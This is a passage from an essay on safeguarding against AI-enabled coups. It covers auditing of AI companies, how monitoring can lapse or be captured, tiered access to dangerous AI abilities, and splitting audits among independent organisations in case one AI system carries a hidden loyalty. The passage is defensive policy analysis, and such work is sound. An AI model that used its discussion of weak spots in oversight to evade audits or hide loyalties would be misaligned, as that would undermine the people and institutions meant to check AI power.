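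The point about opportunists seems plausible, but shared rules can be weaker than they look. The other members of Chile's junta had an interest in keeping their power-sharing agreement, but Pinochet persuaded them to give it up. A contract with an AI company also offers no protection if the company's chief executive is part of the plot.

The removal of an auditor can itself serve as a warning if people have agreed beforehand how to respond. For example, a contract could require an AI company to suspend military deliveries whenever an independent auditor loses access. Without such an agreement, everyone may wait for someone else to object.

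Monitoring can also lapse without anyone attacking it. According to Jonathan Powell's page on *CoupCast*, the coup-forecasting project stopped publishing estimates in August 2021 and changed hands that December. The team later planned to relaunch it in spring 2025. A system for watching AI companies would need money and staff for much longer than most research projects last.

Finally, the monitors could become too powerful themselves. If one agency could inspect every AI company and shut down military robots, its director would be well placed to stage a coup. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the AI company Mistral raises a related objection to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and argues that open models are a check on that power.

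Open models would make exclusive access less likely, but they would also give dangerous abilities to terrorists and hostile states. Davidson and colleagues recommend different levels of sharing for different abilities. They would usually allow wide access to AI that gives strategic advice, and give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee military AI, which would not be released to the public. They consider the risk of a coup greatest when only one person or group has access to a dangerous ability.

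Auditing could also be shared among two or three independent organisations that check each other's findings and use AI from different developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one AI system wouldn't corrupt every audit. No single auditor should be able to give orders to the machines it inspects.

A government could still abuse the system by calling its critics coup plotters. Autocrats already use informers and surveillance to stop opponents from organising, and a programme for preventing coups would give them another excuse. The risk is smaller if monitors track models, computing power and military command systems, and not people's private conversations. This would miss some plots, but few people could carry out an AI-enabled coup without using at least one of these.
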